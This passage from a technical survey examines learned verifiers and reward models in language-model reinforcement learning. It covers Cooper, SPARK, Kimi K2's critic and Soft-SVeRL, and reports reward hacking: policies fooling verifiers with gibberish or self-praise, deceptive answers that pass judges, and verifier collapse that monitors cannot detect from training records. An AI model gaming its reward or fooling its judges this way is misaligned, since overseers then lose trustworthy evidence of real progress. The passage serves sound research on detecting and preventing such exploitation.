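which is lowest when p = a. Once the policy gets 90% of its answers right, this verifier will settle at 0.9 and accept everything. It will be correct 90% of the time and useless as a source of reward. If only 10% of the answers are right, it will reject everything and look equally accurate. Stale examples add to the problem, because they teach the verifier how often the policy used to be right.

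Developers can train on equal numbers of right and wrong answers or give the rarer kind more weight. With 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones, each wrong answer would count nine times as much as a right one. Pairs of one right and one wrong answer are already balanced. Pan and colleagues built a comparison system that didn't balance its examples, and its verifier came to reject nearly everything. Balancing doesn't add variety, however. If a strong policy makes only ten mistakes, giving them more weight still leaves the verifier with only those ten to learn from, and harder problems would be a better source of new ones.

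### Kimi K2's critic

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, applied the idea to its model Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. K2 judges its own responses, and Moonshot calls it the critic in this role. According to *Kimi K2*, Moonshot first taught K2 to judge during supervised fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning, using a mixture of public and in-house preference data, which record which of several responses is better. During reinforcement learning, Moonshot kept updating the critic with K2's latest answers to checkable prompts.

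The critic's judgements serve as the reward on open-ended prompts. K2 writes several responses, and the critic ranks them by comparing pairs against written criteria called rubrics. The core rubrics cover clarity and relevance, conversational fluency, and an objective tone. Two further rules, aimed at reward hacking, are that a response must not begin by praising the user or the question and must not explain why it is good. Moonshot's data team also wrote rubrics for particular kinds of instructions.

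Moonshot intends the continuous updates to carry the objective results from checkable tasks over into the critic's more subjective judgements, and to adjust the critic's standards as the policy changes. Moonshot doesn't specify whether the critic learns from single answers or pairs, how often the updates happen, or what share of the critic's training they make up. Pairs of one right and one wrong answer would match the way the critic works on open-ended prompts.

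It is also unclear how exact the labels are. Moonshot's collection of tasks with "verifiable rewards" includes math, logic puzzles such as Sudoku, and programming tasks with tests. It also includes instruction-following tasks that a language model partly judges, and tasks on safety and faithfulness to a source text that a judge model evaluates. If the critic learned from the whole collection, some of its labels came from other models. For math, science and logic, Moonshot kept only problems that K2, after fine-tuning, sometimes solved and sometimes failed. It did this to give the policy a useful training signal, but this selection would also give the critic a mix of right and wrong answers.

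The section on the critic and the appendices report no ablations (experiments that remove one component to measure its effect). K2 did well on open-ended tasks. Its win rate on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark judged by language models, was 85.0%, compared with 59.3% for DeepSeek-V3. But the two models differ in size, data and nearly every stage of training, so we can't tell from this result what the critic updates contributed.

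Moonshot acknowledges that its rubrics may favor responses that sound confident, even when a question is ambiguous, because they penalize hedging and reward a single clear answer. Even a critic that applied the rubrics perfectly would have this bias.

Moonshot's next major report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes using learned rewards more widely, for coding and search agents as well as conversation. Checkable tasks still receive a rule-based reward, with the learned reward on top of it. Moonshot uses several alternative rubrics for different kinds of tasks to make reward hacking harder. The report's description of the reward models presents them as an extension of K2's self-judging but doesn't mention updates from checkable answers. Moonshot may have dropped that step or just not described it again.

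### Reusing the policy's answers in SPARK

In ordinary reinforcement learning with exact rewards, developers discard the policy's answers and their marks after each update. Liu, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *SPARK*, turned them into three kinds of exercise for the same model:

- **Single answer:** The model sees a problem and one answer, and says whether the answer is right.
- **Pair:** The model sees two answers to a problem and picks the better one.
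- **Reflection:** The model sees a problem and an answer, judges the answer and, if it is wrong, writes a correct solution.

These exercises need no human preference labels or separate verifier. Exact checks supply all of the policy's reward during training, so a lenient judge can't inflate it. Liu and colleagues describe a loop in which better judging gives the policy better training signals. With exact rewards, though, better judging can help the policy only through the weights that the judge and policy share, or after training, when the model checks its own work.

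They trained three models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, one for text and two that also read images ("VL"), each on 19,000 to 25,000 problems. The table shows average scores on math benchmarks and on judging benchmarks. In the "Both skills" comparison run, they trained answering and judging with GRPO but without SPARK's on-policy exercises and reflection.

| Starting model | Benchmarks | No training | Answering only | Both skills | SPARK |
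|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Math | 51.2% | 51.8% | 53.2% | 56.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Judging | 45.3% | 44.4% | 46.0% | 57.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Math | 49.1% | 55.2% | 56.5% | 58.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Judging | 42.0% | 50.0% | 52.7% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Math | 57.2% | not reported | 63.4% | 65.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Judging | 58.0% | not reported | 55.9% | 61.0% |

SPARK improved judging by 12.0 points for the text model, 12.1 for the smaller visual model and 3.0 for the larger one. The text model's gain is the best evidence that the recycled answers helped, because training it only to answer problems slightly lowered its judging score. For the smaller visual model, training on answering alone produced 8.0 of the 12.1 points. SPARK introduced fresh examples and reflection at the same time, so comparing it with "both skills" doesn't separate their effects.

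Training only on judging lowered the text model's judging score from 45.3% to 42.0%, which Liu and colleagues attribute to overfitting. The averages give math extra weight because they count the math part of each judging benchmark twice. The smaller visual model's score rose from 35.5% to 65.1% on the math part of the visual benchmark, but only from 38.8% to 39.2% on the math part of the text benchmark. On the full benchmarks, which also cover other subjects, the model gained 15.0 points on the visual one and 3.5 on the text one.

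Part of the math gain comes from extra computation at test time. A SPARK model judges its own answer and keeps revising it until it accepts the result. The math scores in the table appear to include this procedure for SPARK but not for the other models. When the smaller visual model trained only on answering used the procedure, its score rose from 55.2% to 56.6%, which reduces SPARK's lead from 3.6 points to 2.2. The untrained model's score fell from 49.1% to 39.9% with the procedure because it misjudged its own answers too often.

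Liu and colleagues also tested what the exercises should contain. The smaller visual model scored 52.7% on judging when the exercises showed only final answers and 54.9% when they showed the reasoning. Using both kinds gave 54.1% on judging but the best math score, 58.8% compared with 56.9% for either kind alone. A judge seems to learn more from exercises that show the reasoning, though the differences are small.

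### Choosing right and wrong answers in Cooper

Cooper uses its learned verifier to reward the policy, so the verifier's mistakes can directly harm the policy's training. In each training step, the policy generates 16 answers to every problem in the batch. After the policy's update, the verifier trains on one pair of answers per problem, using the pairwise loss given above.

The checker is more reliable when it accepts an answer than when it rejects one, and Hong and colleagues designed the pairs around this. Since 96% of the answers it accepts are right, they pick the right answer at random from those. For the wrong answer, they use the assistant model's wrong rewrite of the accepted answer rather than a rejected answer, because more than a quarter of the rejected answers may be right. If the checker doesn't reject the rewrite, the assistant tries again. The assistant is a copy of the model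 that the policy started from, so it brings in no knowledge from a stronger model.

This produces cleaner labels, but it has two drawbacks. If the checker accepts none of the 16 answers, there is nothing to rewrite and the verifier skips the problem, so it isn't trained on the problems that are hardest for the policy. The wrong answers are also ordinary solutions with a wrong ending, which may differ from what the policy itself would write to fool the verifier.

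The method nevertheless prevented the collapse that occurred with a frozen verifier. With the Qwen policy, that collapse began after about 120 steps. When the verifier was updated, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy kept improving. A second policy, Llama-3.2-1B, showed the same pattern. Its average on five math benchmarks was 38.5% before training, 24.8% after training with the frozen verifier and 42.7% after training with the updated one.

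The verifier's accuracy on a fixed set of test answers stayed within half a point of 89.7% throughout the run, so the updates didn't make it noticeably better at judging ordinary answers. They may have corrected it on the few kinds of answers that the policy was learning to exploit, which would barely affect its accuracy on a general test set. Or they may have helped by changing the verifier a little at every step, so that no weakness lasted long enough for the policy to exploit fully. A run with the policy's own wrong answers in place of the rewrites could help distinguish these explanations, but Hong and colleagues compared only updated and frozen verifiers.

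Training on pairs doesn't determine the overall level of the verifier's scores, but this caused no visible trouble. When Hong and colleagues rounded each score to 0 or 1 at a threshold of 0.5, the Qwen policy's final average was 57.9%, compared with 58.0% when they used unrounded scores. If the verifier had become much more lenient or strict, rounding would have given most answers the same reward.

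Cooper outperformed the rule-based checker by only about half a point for both policies, so on math problems with reference answers it offers little beyond the checker alone. It is mainly useful as a controlled test, because it compares the same verifier with and without updates from known answers.

### Expert labels for proofs in DeepSeekMath-V2

Checking the final answer doesn't work for mathematical proofs, because the reasoning itself has to be judged. For *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), DeepSeek trained a verifier that reads a proof, lists its faults and gives it a score: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. Mathematical experts provided the first labels by scoring proofs written by a model.

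Part of the verifier's reward depended on how close its score, s, was to the expert's, s*. This part was 1 − |s − s*|, so a verifier that gave 1 to a proof the expert scored 0.5 got 0.5 for this part. But a verifier can reach the right score for the wrong reason, for example by giving 0 to a flawed proof because of a fault that isn't there. DeepSeek therefore trained a second judge to check whether the faults the verifier listed were real, and made its assessment part of the verifier's reward.

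The verifier then served as the reward model for training a proof writer. As the writer improved, its proofs became harder to score and expert labelling became too slow, so DeepSeek began to label proofs automatically through repeated verification. The verifier examined each proof many times, and other runs checked any faults it reported. If enough checks confirmed the most serious verdict, the proof got that score. If the checks confirmed none of the reported faults, the proof got a 1. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced expert labels entirely.

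Only the early labels are gold labels, since they come from outside the models. The models produce the later ones, so an error that the verifier makes consistently could persist however often the check is repeated, just as a vote can't correct an error that most voters make. The risk is smaller than with a plain vote because the models must point to a specific fault and then confirm it, which is easier than judging a whole proof. But a proof with a subtle gap that every run misses would still get full marks.

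### Label source, label form and update schedule

| System | Source of the labels | Form of the examples | When the verifier is updated | What its judgements reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Kimi K2* | Preference data, then results on checkable prompts | Not specified for the checkable prompts | Continuously during reinforcement learning | Open-ended responses |
| SPARK, by Liu and colleagues | Exact checks of the policy's answers | Single answers, pairs and corrections | Throughout reinforcement learning | Nothing during training |
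| Cooper, by Hong and colleagues | Checker for right answers, assistant model and checker for wrong ones | Pairs | At every training step | Math answers |
| *DeepSeekMath-V2* | Experts, then repeated verification by models | Scores of 0, 0.5 or 1 with a list of faults | In separate rounds | Proofs |

How often the verifier is updated depends partly on how quickly labels arrive. A program can mark thousands of math answers within a training step, so Cooper can update its verifier almost as soon as the policy changes. Experts take far longer to score proofs, so it is more practical to train the verifier in separate rounds. During each round, however, the proof writer trains against a fixed verifier and can learn to exploit its weaknesses, and the verifier can't learn from the resulting proofs until the next round.

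## When the model and its verifier share weights

Kimi K2 and SPARK each use one set of weights for answering and judging, so an update meant to improve the answers also changes the judge. The reward can then rise because the answers are better or because the judge has become more lenient.

### Splitting a rise in reward into two parts

Let π(y) be the probability that the policy gives answer y to a prompt, and r(y) the probability that the verifier accepts that answer. The expected reward J is the sum of π(y)r(y) over all possible answers. If an update changes π to π′ and r to r′, the expected reward changes by

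J′ − J = Σ [π′(y) − π(y)] r(y) + Σ π′(y) [r′(y) − r(y)].

The first sum is the answer effect, the change the old verifier would have measured. The second is the leniency effect, the change in verdicts on the new answers. This effect is zero if the verifier is frozen.

Suppose a policy is right half the time, and its verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. The expected reward is 0.65. After some training, the policy is right 55% of the time, and the verifier accepts 95% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones. The expected reward is now about 0.84, but with the old verifier it would be 0.675. The answer effect accounts for 0.025 of the increase of about 0.19, and the leniency effect accounts for the rest.

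Even the answer effect may not reflect real improvement, because the policy can learn to write wrong answers that the old verifier accepts. This happened in the self-judging loop that Zhou studied, where a frozen copy of the original judge accepted more of the wrong answers after training.

GRPO computes its update from the answer effect alone. It treats each reward as a fixed number and makes high-scoring answers more probable, without calculating how the same change in the weights will alter later verdicts. If the two roles share weights, the verdicts also change as a side effect. This could cause problems because, according to Dash and colleagues, the answers a model produces most readily may also be the ones it is most overconfident about when judging. If training also reinforces favorable verdicts, leniency becomes part of the training objective.

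### Measuring the two effects separately

*Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (Chen and Pan, 2026) compares a shared judge with a frozen one in otherwise matched training runs of Scale-RAE, an image generator whose language component can also judge whether an image fits its prompt. The shared judge used the weights being trained, while the frozen judge used the original weights. Both sets of runs used GRPO with rewards treated as fixed numbers, so the shared judge could change only as a side effect.

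In both sets, the judge's scores rose while three outside scoring models rated the images lower. On GenEval, a test of whether images contain what the prompt describes, the score fell by 7.6 points with the frozen judge and by 9.4 with the shared one, so most of the loss occurred even when the judge couldn't change. The images still looked coherent but departed from their prompts, as when a white truck became a van.

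To test the judge, Chen and Pan prepared pairs of good and bad images for the same prompts before training began. They measured how reliably the judge scored the good images above the bad ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The result stayed at 0.812 with frozen weights and fell to 0.630 with shared weights. Adding the same amount to every score wouldn't change this result, so the shared judge had become worse at telling good images from bad, whether or not it had also become more lenient.

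Freezing the judge protected it from these changes but let it go out of date. The correlation between its rankings and the outside models' fell from 0.76 to 0.18 as the generator changed. Chen and Pan then tried updating the judge between rounds by training it on its own verdicts on the latest images. Each update helped only briefly, and over five rounds the best correlation reached in a round fell from 0.50 to 0.19. Quality improved only when they also used outside scores for some of the images. These results come from image generators, so the relative size of the two effects may differ in language models.

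### Always-yes collapse

Dash and colleagues at Cohere studied the problem in Command R7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model. They used 56,339 prompts with explicit constraints, such as a word limit or a forbidden word. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, turned each prompt into a checklist, usually of five to eight yes-or-no questions. The verifier answered one question at a time, and the policy earned reward for the items it satisfied.

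A program can check every constraint in these prompts, but the researchers used it only to measure the results, not to compute the training reward. Their main test was IFEval, which has 541 prompts with the same 25 types of constraint. Command R7B scored 73.9% before training.

When the policy and verifier shared weights and trained jointly on the verifier's scores, the IFEval score fell to 55.1% after 400 steps. Dash and colleagues attribute this to always-yes collapse, in which the verifier approves nearly every item whether or not the answer satisfies it. The evidence is indirect because IFEval measures the quality of the policy's answers rather than the verifier's errors.

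A verifier that approves everything should stop GRPO from learning, because equal rewards give zero advantages. The fall in performance may instead have come from noise before the verifier reached that state. Suppose seven of eight answers get full marks, and the eighth loses a point because the verifier wrongly answers No once. GRPO's original formula gives the eighth answer an advantage of about −2.65 and the others +0.38, even if all eight are equally good. As the scores reflect fewer real differences in quality, more of the updates could come from such errors.

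In a separate run, a frozen copy of the starting model served as the verifier. The policy scored 73.83% after 200 steps, almost the same as its starting score. The starting model was apparently too weak a verifier to improve the policy, but with its weights fixed it did not visibly harm it either. This run is only loosely comparable to the one that collapsed because it was half as long.

### The three parts of the Soft-SVeRL objective

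To prevent collapse, Dash and colleagues had the verifier vote several times on each item and trained the shared model to maximize

J = J_gen + λ_v J_ver − λ_p J_part,

where λ_v and λ_p set the strength of the last two terms.

The first term, J_gen, is the reward for the policy's answers. An item counts as satisfied if at least 75% of the votes are Yes. The reward is 1 if an answer satisfies every item, and otherwise b times the share of items it satisfies, where b is a fixed scale. If b is 0.5, an answer that satisfies seven of eight items gets about 0.44, so satisfying the last item more than doubles the reward.

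The second term, J_ver, trains the model as a verifier. The model is given a prompt, an answer and one checklist item, and gets a reward of 1 if its verdict matches a stored label. Some examples come from a fixed gold buffer with known labels. Others come from a replay buffer, which the loop fills with the policy's recent answers, labeled by the model's own votes. The loop stores an item as satisfied if at least 75% of the votes on it are Yes, and as not satisfied if at most 37.5% are. It doesn't store items in between.

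With eight votes, a positive label needs at least six Yes votes and a negative one at least five No votes. The bar is higher for positive labels because of the concern about leniency. With three votes, a positive label needs all three to be Yes, because two out of three (67%) is too low.

The third term, J_part, applies when an answer fails at least one item by the 75% rule. It penalizes the Yes votes on all of that answer's items, so training makes those votes less probable.

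### One answer with three checklist items

The earlier request was for a list of three bullets that must mention Paris and avoid the word "travel". Suppose the verifier votes eight times on each item of one answer.

| Item | Yes votes | Counts as satisfied | Label stored for replay | Penalty on Yes votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has three bullets | 7 of 8 | Yes | Satisfied | Applies |
| Mentions Paris | 4 of 8 | No | None | Applies |
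| Avoids "travel" | 2 of 8 | No | Not satisfied | Applies |

The answer satisfies one of the three items, so its reward is b/3, or about 0.17 if b is 0.5. The loop stores the first and third items for replay and leaves out the second because the votes on it are split.

The penalty covers all 13 Yes votes, including the seven for the bullets, which the answer may contain. On that item, the replay label trains the model to vote Yes while the penalty trains it to vote No. The penalty applies because the answer failed elsewhere, and the loop has no outside evidence about which Yes votes are mistaken. On an eight-item checklist, one failed item can cause correct Yes votes on the other seven to be penalized. This is a reason to keep λ_p small, since too much pressure against Yes could produce the opposite failure, a verifier that rejects everything, which Pan and colleagues saw in a different system.

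The penalty also has no effect if the verifier approves every item of every answer, because no answer then counts as failed. The replay buffer receives only positive labels from then on, so only gold examples labeled "not satisfied" and any older negative labels still in the buffer push the verifier back towards rejecting items. The penalty can therefore slow a drift towards approving everything, but it can't reverse that drift once it is complete.

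Dash and colleagues derive the penalty from a standard result about training with a KL penalty of strength β. For a fixed reward R, the best possible policy π* satisfies

log π*(y|x) = log π_ref(y|x) + R(x,y)/β − log Z(x),

where π_ref is the reference model and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. If the verifier adds the same amount to the score of every answer, R/β and log Z rise equally, and the best policy stays the same. Uniform leniency is worthless by this standard, although it raises the measured reward.

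To make π* give more probability to good answers, we raise the verifier's scores for good answers and lower its scores for answers that π* itself would write. The lowering comes from log Z, and J_part approximates it. The approximation deliberately lowers the scores of only some of the policy's answers, because lowering them all would also penalize good ones.

### What the stabilizers achieved

The table shows IFEval scores for the different verifiers. GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B are open models from OpenAI, used here as separate, frozen verifiers.

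| Verifier during training | Training steps | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 73.89% |
| Shared, no stabilizers | 400 | 55.1% |
| Shared, gold labels, 3 votes, λ_p = 0.5 | 100 | 74.77% |
| Shared, gold labels, 3 votes, λ_p = 0.1 | 100 | 75.56% |
| Shared, gold and replay labels, 3 votes | 100 | 76.27% |
| Shared, gold and replay labels, 8 votes | 100 | 77.02% |
| Frozen copy of the starting model | 200 | 73.83% |
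| GPT-OSS-20B | 500 | 84.20% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 500 | 85.00% |
| Rule-based checker | 500 | 88.92% |

Reducing the penalty, adding replay labels and adding votes each improved the score by 0.7 to 0.8 points, or about four of the 541 test prompts. Dash and colleagues report each setting's score at its best learning rate, so differences this small could partly reflect chance. The total gain of 3.1 points is more convincing.

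These runs lasted only 100 steps, a quarter as long as the run that collapsed. They show that the stabilized loop can improve the model at first, but not that it would remain stable for 400 steps. All four also used gold labels, so we can't tell whether the penalty and replay labels alone could prevent collapse.

The policy scored much higher when trained with separate verifiers, though the table shows those scores after five times as many steps as the self-verified runs. After 200 steps, still twice the self-verified length, it had reached 82.41% with GPT-OSS-20B, 84.00% with GPT-OSS-120B and 87.20% with the rule-based checker. The lead of more than five points over the self-verified score of 77.02% probably reflects better judges as well as longer training.

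Some of the remaining gap to the rule-based checker came from the checklists. When GPT-OSS-120B judged the true constraints instead of DeepSeek-R1's questions, the policy reached 86.58% after 200 steps, which closed about four-fifths of the gap. Most of the rest presumably came from the verifier's mistakes.

The best self-verified run also beat the run with a frozen copy of the same starting model, 77.02% to 73.83%, in half as many steps. This suggests that training the verifier improved the result. However, the frozen copy voted only once on each item, and practice at judging constraints may have directly helped the shared model follow them.

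### Where outside information enters

The replay labels come from the model's own votes. Replay can make verdicts more consistent, and it trains the verifier on the policy's current answers, but it can't correct an error that most of the votes share. Only the gold labels bring in outside information, and Dash and colleagues list the need for them as a limitation of their method.

The gold buffer is fixed, so its examples can become outdated as the model changes. *V1* (2026) trained one model to write code and to compare solutions, and found that training on the model's current solutions worked better than training on solutions the base model had written beforehand.

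For constraints like those in IFEval, a program can label the policy's current answers item by item, so the training loop could have labels that are both up to date and from outside the model. Dash and colleagues withheld those labels to study the harder case. With known-answer problems in the training mix, developers could use exact labels for the checkable items and keep the model's own votes for the rest.

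### Shared weights with an exact reward on code

Sharing weights is safer if the model's verdicts don't determine the policy's reward. In *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests*, Nunez and Najafirad (2026) trained one model to write both programs and tests for them. The programs earned reward only for passing trusted tests that came with each problem, so the model couldn't raise that reward by writing easier tests.

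The model's own tests could still become useless. If a test earns reward whenever all correct programs pass it, the model can most easily earn that reward by writing a test that every program passes. Nunez and Najafirad call this permissiveness collapse. They instead rewarded each test for how much its results revealed about the programs' scores on the trusted tests. Suppose two programs pass all the trusted tests and two pass none. A new test that only the good programs pass earns log 2, or about 0.69. A test that all four pass earns zero, and so does one that only the bad programs pass.

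A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way averaged 35.9% on five coding benchmarks, compared with 30.2% before training. Training it only to write programs gave 33.5%, so also training it to write tests added 2.4 points. Most of that gain disappeared with the reward that permissive tests could satisfy, which gave an average of 33.9%.

SPARK's recipe improved both math and judging in its original experiments, but Batjargal and Tomuro (2026) got a less favorable result when they adapted it in *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct on 311 short Python problems from the MBPP collection. They froze the original weights and trained only an adapter, a small set of added weights equal to about 1% of the model.

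One run used GRPO with rewards from running the programs against unit tests. The other also reused the programs as training exercises after each GRPO update. In the main exercise, the model was given a failed program and its error message and trained to reproduce a correct program, which was one of its own passing programs if available and otherwise the MBPP reference solution. A second exercise, with one-twentieth of the weight, was to choose the better of two programs. The researchers dropped SPARK's exercise of judging a single answer because its one-word targets were so unlike full programs.

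They tested both runs on 100 other MBPP problems and on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The table gives the share of single attempts that passed all tests and each run's KL divergence from the original model.

| Training | Iteration | HumanEval | Held-out MBPP | Training problems | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 79.6% | 63.4% | not reported | not reported |
| Test results only | 5 | 79.6% | 63.6% | 67.2% | 0.0024 |
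| Test results and recycling | 5 | 77.1% | 62.8% | 65.7% | 0.0822 |
| Test results and recycling | 6 | 77.4% | 63.2% | 69.6% | 0.0957 |

At iteration 5, the recycling run had moved about 34 times as far from the original model by this measure, despite a stronger KL penalty (0.03 compared with 0.02). The programs used in its GRPO updates also became shorter, falling from an average of 185 tokens at the first iteration to 95 at the fifth, while the average in the other run stayed near 180.

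The difference in HumanEval scores at iteration 5 is about four problems, and each run used a single random seed, so it could be due to chance. The differences in divergence and length are much larger. But a high KL divergence isn't harmful in itself, since a policy has to move away from its starting point to learn anything.

### Drift of the policy or of the verifier

Batjargal and Tomuro call their finding single-adapter policy drift, which is a different problem from verifier drift. All the reward in their GRPO updates came from running programs, so by design a more lenient judge couldn't have increased it. The KL divergence measured changes in how the model wrote, and they didn't report how accurately it judged programs, so the experiment can't show whether the verifier drifted.

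The exercises are a likelier cause. Most of their weight was on imitating correct programs, including some reference solutions the model hadn't written. This could have made its programs shorter and unlike its usual output even without any training in judgement. The recycling run also made more updates than the other run, and the researchers didn't compare runs with equal numbers of updates. They acknowledge that their result applies to this mixture of exercises, not to co-training in general.

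The two code studies suggest that what the model is trained to do in its second role matters at least as much as whether the two roles share weights. Nunez and Najafirad rewarded their model for writing useful tests, while Batjargal and Tomuro mostly trained theirs to copy supplied targets. The studies also differ in model size, data and length of training, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### What separate weights would change

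Separate weights remove the side effect that Chen and Pan measured, but they don't replace outside labels. The policy can still exploit the verifier's existing mistakes, as it did in Chen and Pan's and Cooper's runs with a frozen verifier. A separate verifier can also drift if it trains on its own labels.

Separate adapters could stop training for one role from interfering with the other. Batjargal and Tomuro propose giving the policy and the judge their own adapters on the same frozen base model, which would add little memory, but they haven't tested this. Experiments on other combinations of roles give mixed results.

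Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, trained groups of roles with exact rewards on math and code. In one arrangement, three copies of a model solved a problem, and an aggregator chose one of their answers or combined them. For a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on math, accuracy peaked at 50.9% when solving and aggregating used separate adapters, and at 46.5% when they shared one.

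Much of the shared adapter's disadvantage came from how the training averaged its loss, which gave every output the same total weight regardless of length. Each token in a 10-token verdict would then count 100 times as much as each token in a 1,000-token solution. Roles with short outputs therefore had a disproportionate influence on the shared weights, and the solving roles learned slowly. When Zeng and colleagues corrected the weighting, the shared adapter learned as quickly and peaked as high as the separate ones. Verdicts are usually much shorter than answers, so a shared policy and verifier could have the same problem.

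In *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026), where one role searched for information and another wrote the answer, a shared adapter did slightly better early in training and separate adapters did better later. But *Perturb, Repair, Verify* (2026), which trained a model on images and text, found no benefit from separation. The model averaged 86.9% on the main group of tests with fully shared weights, 86.4% with separate adapters and 85.1% with a frozen copy of the model as the verifier. Updating the verifier mattered more there than separating it from the policy.

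Separating the weights also has a drawback when known answers supply the verifier's labels, because the policy benefits from those labels only through the better verifier's rewards. With shared weights, learning to recognize a wrong solution may also help the model avoid writing one, as the gain from test-writing suggests.

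## Combining an exact check and a learned score in one reward

When a problem has a known answer, developers can also add the checker's verdict to the policy's reward, alongside the learned verifier's output. The checker can reject wrong answers that the learned verifier would accept, and the learned verifier can accept right answers that the checker can't parse. The formula that combines the two determines how much of each benefit the policy gets. In the formulas below, c is the checker's verdict (1 for accept, 0 for reject), v is a learned yes-or-no verdict, and s is a learned score on a continuous scale.

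### Asking the learned verifier about rejected answers

In one design, the checker decides first and the learned verifier sees only the answers that the checker rejects. The reward is

r = c + (1 − c)v,

so an answer earns 1 if either of them accepts it. Huang and colleagues used this hybrid in their rechecking experiment, where it raised the policy's average math score by 2.3 points over the checker alone and added about a quarter to the training time.

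The hybrid rejects a right answer only if the checker and the learned verifier both reject it. On DeepscaleR, the collection of math problems used in that experiment, the checker rejected 6.5% of right answers in a test before training. The learned verifier, an untuned model with 1.5 billion parameters, rejected half of those, so the hybrid rejected about 3%. The hybrid accepts a wrong answer if either of the two accepts it. If the checker accepts a share f of wrong answers and the learned verifier accepts a share g of the rest, the hybrid accepts f + (1 − f)g, which is never less than f. In the same test, precision (the share of accepted answers that were right) fell from 99.5% with the checker alone to 98.6% with the hybrid.

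The hybrid helps more where the checker is weaker. On a collection of questions from physics, finance and other subjects, the checker recognized only 47% of right answers. A policy trained on these questions with the checker alone scored 41.4% on GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test. A policy trained with a hybrid that used a different learned verifier scored 45.0%.

The weakness of this design is that a rejection by the checker doesn't block the reward. If the policy writes nonsense and the checker rejects it, the learned verifier's score alone determines whether the nonsense earns full reward.

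### A more accurate verifier that the policy could fool

To improve the hybrid, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned its learned verifier on about 20,000 judgements that agreed with GPT-4o's. They tested it on answers that the checker had rejected, about one in six of which was right. The verifier's recall (the share of right answers it recognized) rose from 0.49 to 0.62, and its precision rose from 0.68 to 0.73.

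The tuned verifier was nevertheless a worse source of reward. When it was used in training, the policy learned to earn reward with single characters and gibberish, and its best average was 55.6, barely above the 55.0 from the checker alone. To measure the exploitation, the researchers sampled 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint and used GPT-4o to compute a reference reward for the policy's answers. Human annotators agreed closely with GPT-4o on such judgements.

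The training reward diverged from the reference after about 450 rounds. With the untuned verifier or the checker alone, the two stayed close throughout. On the science questions, the tuned verifier's reward diverged from the reference after about 200 steps, and the gap reached about 0.2. The resulting policy scored 35.9% on GPQA-Diamond, down from 36.4% before training.

Without an outside reference, the rising reward would have looked like progress. Suppose a verifier accepts 60% of a policy's answers and 10% of those are wrong, so 54% of all answers are both right and accepted. If acceptance later rises to 80% but 40% of the accepted answers are wrong, the reward rises by 20 points while the share of answers that are both right and accepted falls to 48%. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that the training record can't distinguish such a run from one that really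 improved. The proof covers a fixed verifier that accepts every right answer. The prompts, answers, rewards and gradients would be the same whichever accepted answers were wrong, so no monitor that uses only this record can detect the errors. Detecting them requires audits, which provide true labels for some of the accepted answers.

Huang and colleagues also tested the verifiers with 13 kinds of deceptive answers to 471 problems. Tuning had made their verifier easier to fool in several ways. For one kind of deception, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 21.7% to 35.0%. The untuned verifier also failed many tests, even though the policy never exploited it in training. The researchers suspect the policy wasn't strong enough to find the verifier's weaknesses, so a more capable policy might exploit them.

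A third verifier, xVerify-3B, gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning. It accepted at most 1.1% of the deceptive answers in each of the six main categories. When it was used in the hybrid, the gap between the training reward and the reference never exceeded 0.004. The researchers suggest that written reasoning gives a deceptive answer more opportunity to influence the verdict. However, the verifier that Pan and colleagues co-trained became much less accurate when it stopped reasoning before giving its verdict. Skipping the reasoning may therefore suit a fixed verifier better than one that is still learning.

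### Adding the two with weights

Developers can instead add the checker's verdict and the learned score:

r = wc + (1 − w)s,

where w is the checker's weight. Under this formula a wrong answer earns more than a right one whenever its learned score is higher by more than w/(1 − w). With w at 0.5, a lead of more than 1 point is enough, and with w at 0.9 it takes more than 9. If s always lies between 0 and 1, any w above 0.5 keeps right answers ahead, provided the checker's verdicts are correct. Many reward models have no fixed range, however, and their scores can differ by several points.

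Alibaba's Qwen team used a weighted combination in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026). The model predicts how a computer environment will respond to an action, such as the text a terminal will print after a command. A language-model judge compares the prediction with the real response and gives it 1 to 5 points for each of five qualities, including format and factual accuracy, for a total of 5 to 25. For some training examples, a program also checks the prediction and gives it 0 or 25. The team combined the judge's score and the program's score at a ratio of 9 to 1.

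The team based part of the reward on the program because the policy had learned to influence the judge. The policy inserted praise for its own output into its predictions, which raised the judge's scores without making the predictions more accurate, but praise has no effect on the program. The team also told the judge to require an exact match wherever the response was fully predictable, and gave it only the prediction, without the policy's reasoning. Because the team applied these measures together, it's unclear how much the program contributed to the stable training that followed.

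If the ratio is read as a weighted sum, failing the check lowers the reward by 2.5 points out of 25. A prediction that fails can still outrank one that passes if the judge gives it three more points, so the program doesn't guarantee that correct predictions rank first. The program matters most when the judge's scores no longer differ between predictions. Suppose the judge gives four predictions 23 points each, and two of them pass the check. Those two get a reward of 23.2 and the others get 20.7, a difference that comes entirely from the program. If the training method divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are +1 and −1, as large as they would be with the program alone.

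### Keeping the learned score within ranges

Researchers at Meta and the University of Wisconsin–Madison developed a method called HERO (Hybrid Ensemble Reward Optimization), in which the learned score can't overturn the checker's verdict. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, first separate the policy's answers to a problem into those the checker accepts and those it rejects. They then rescale the learned scores within each set, a step they call stratified normalization:

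- For rejected answers, r = −α + 2αm.
- For accepted answers, r = 1 − β + 2βm.

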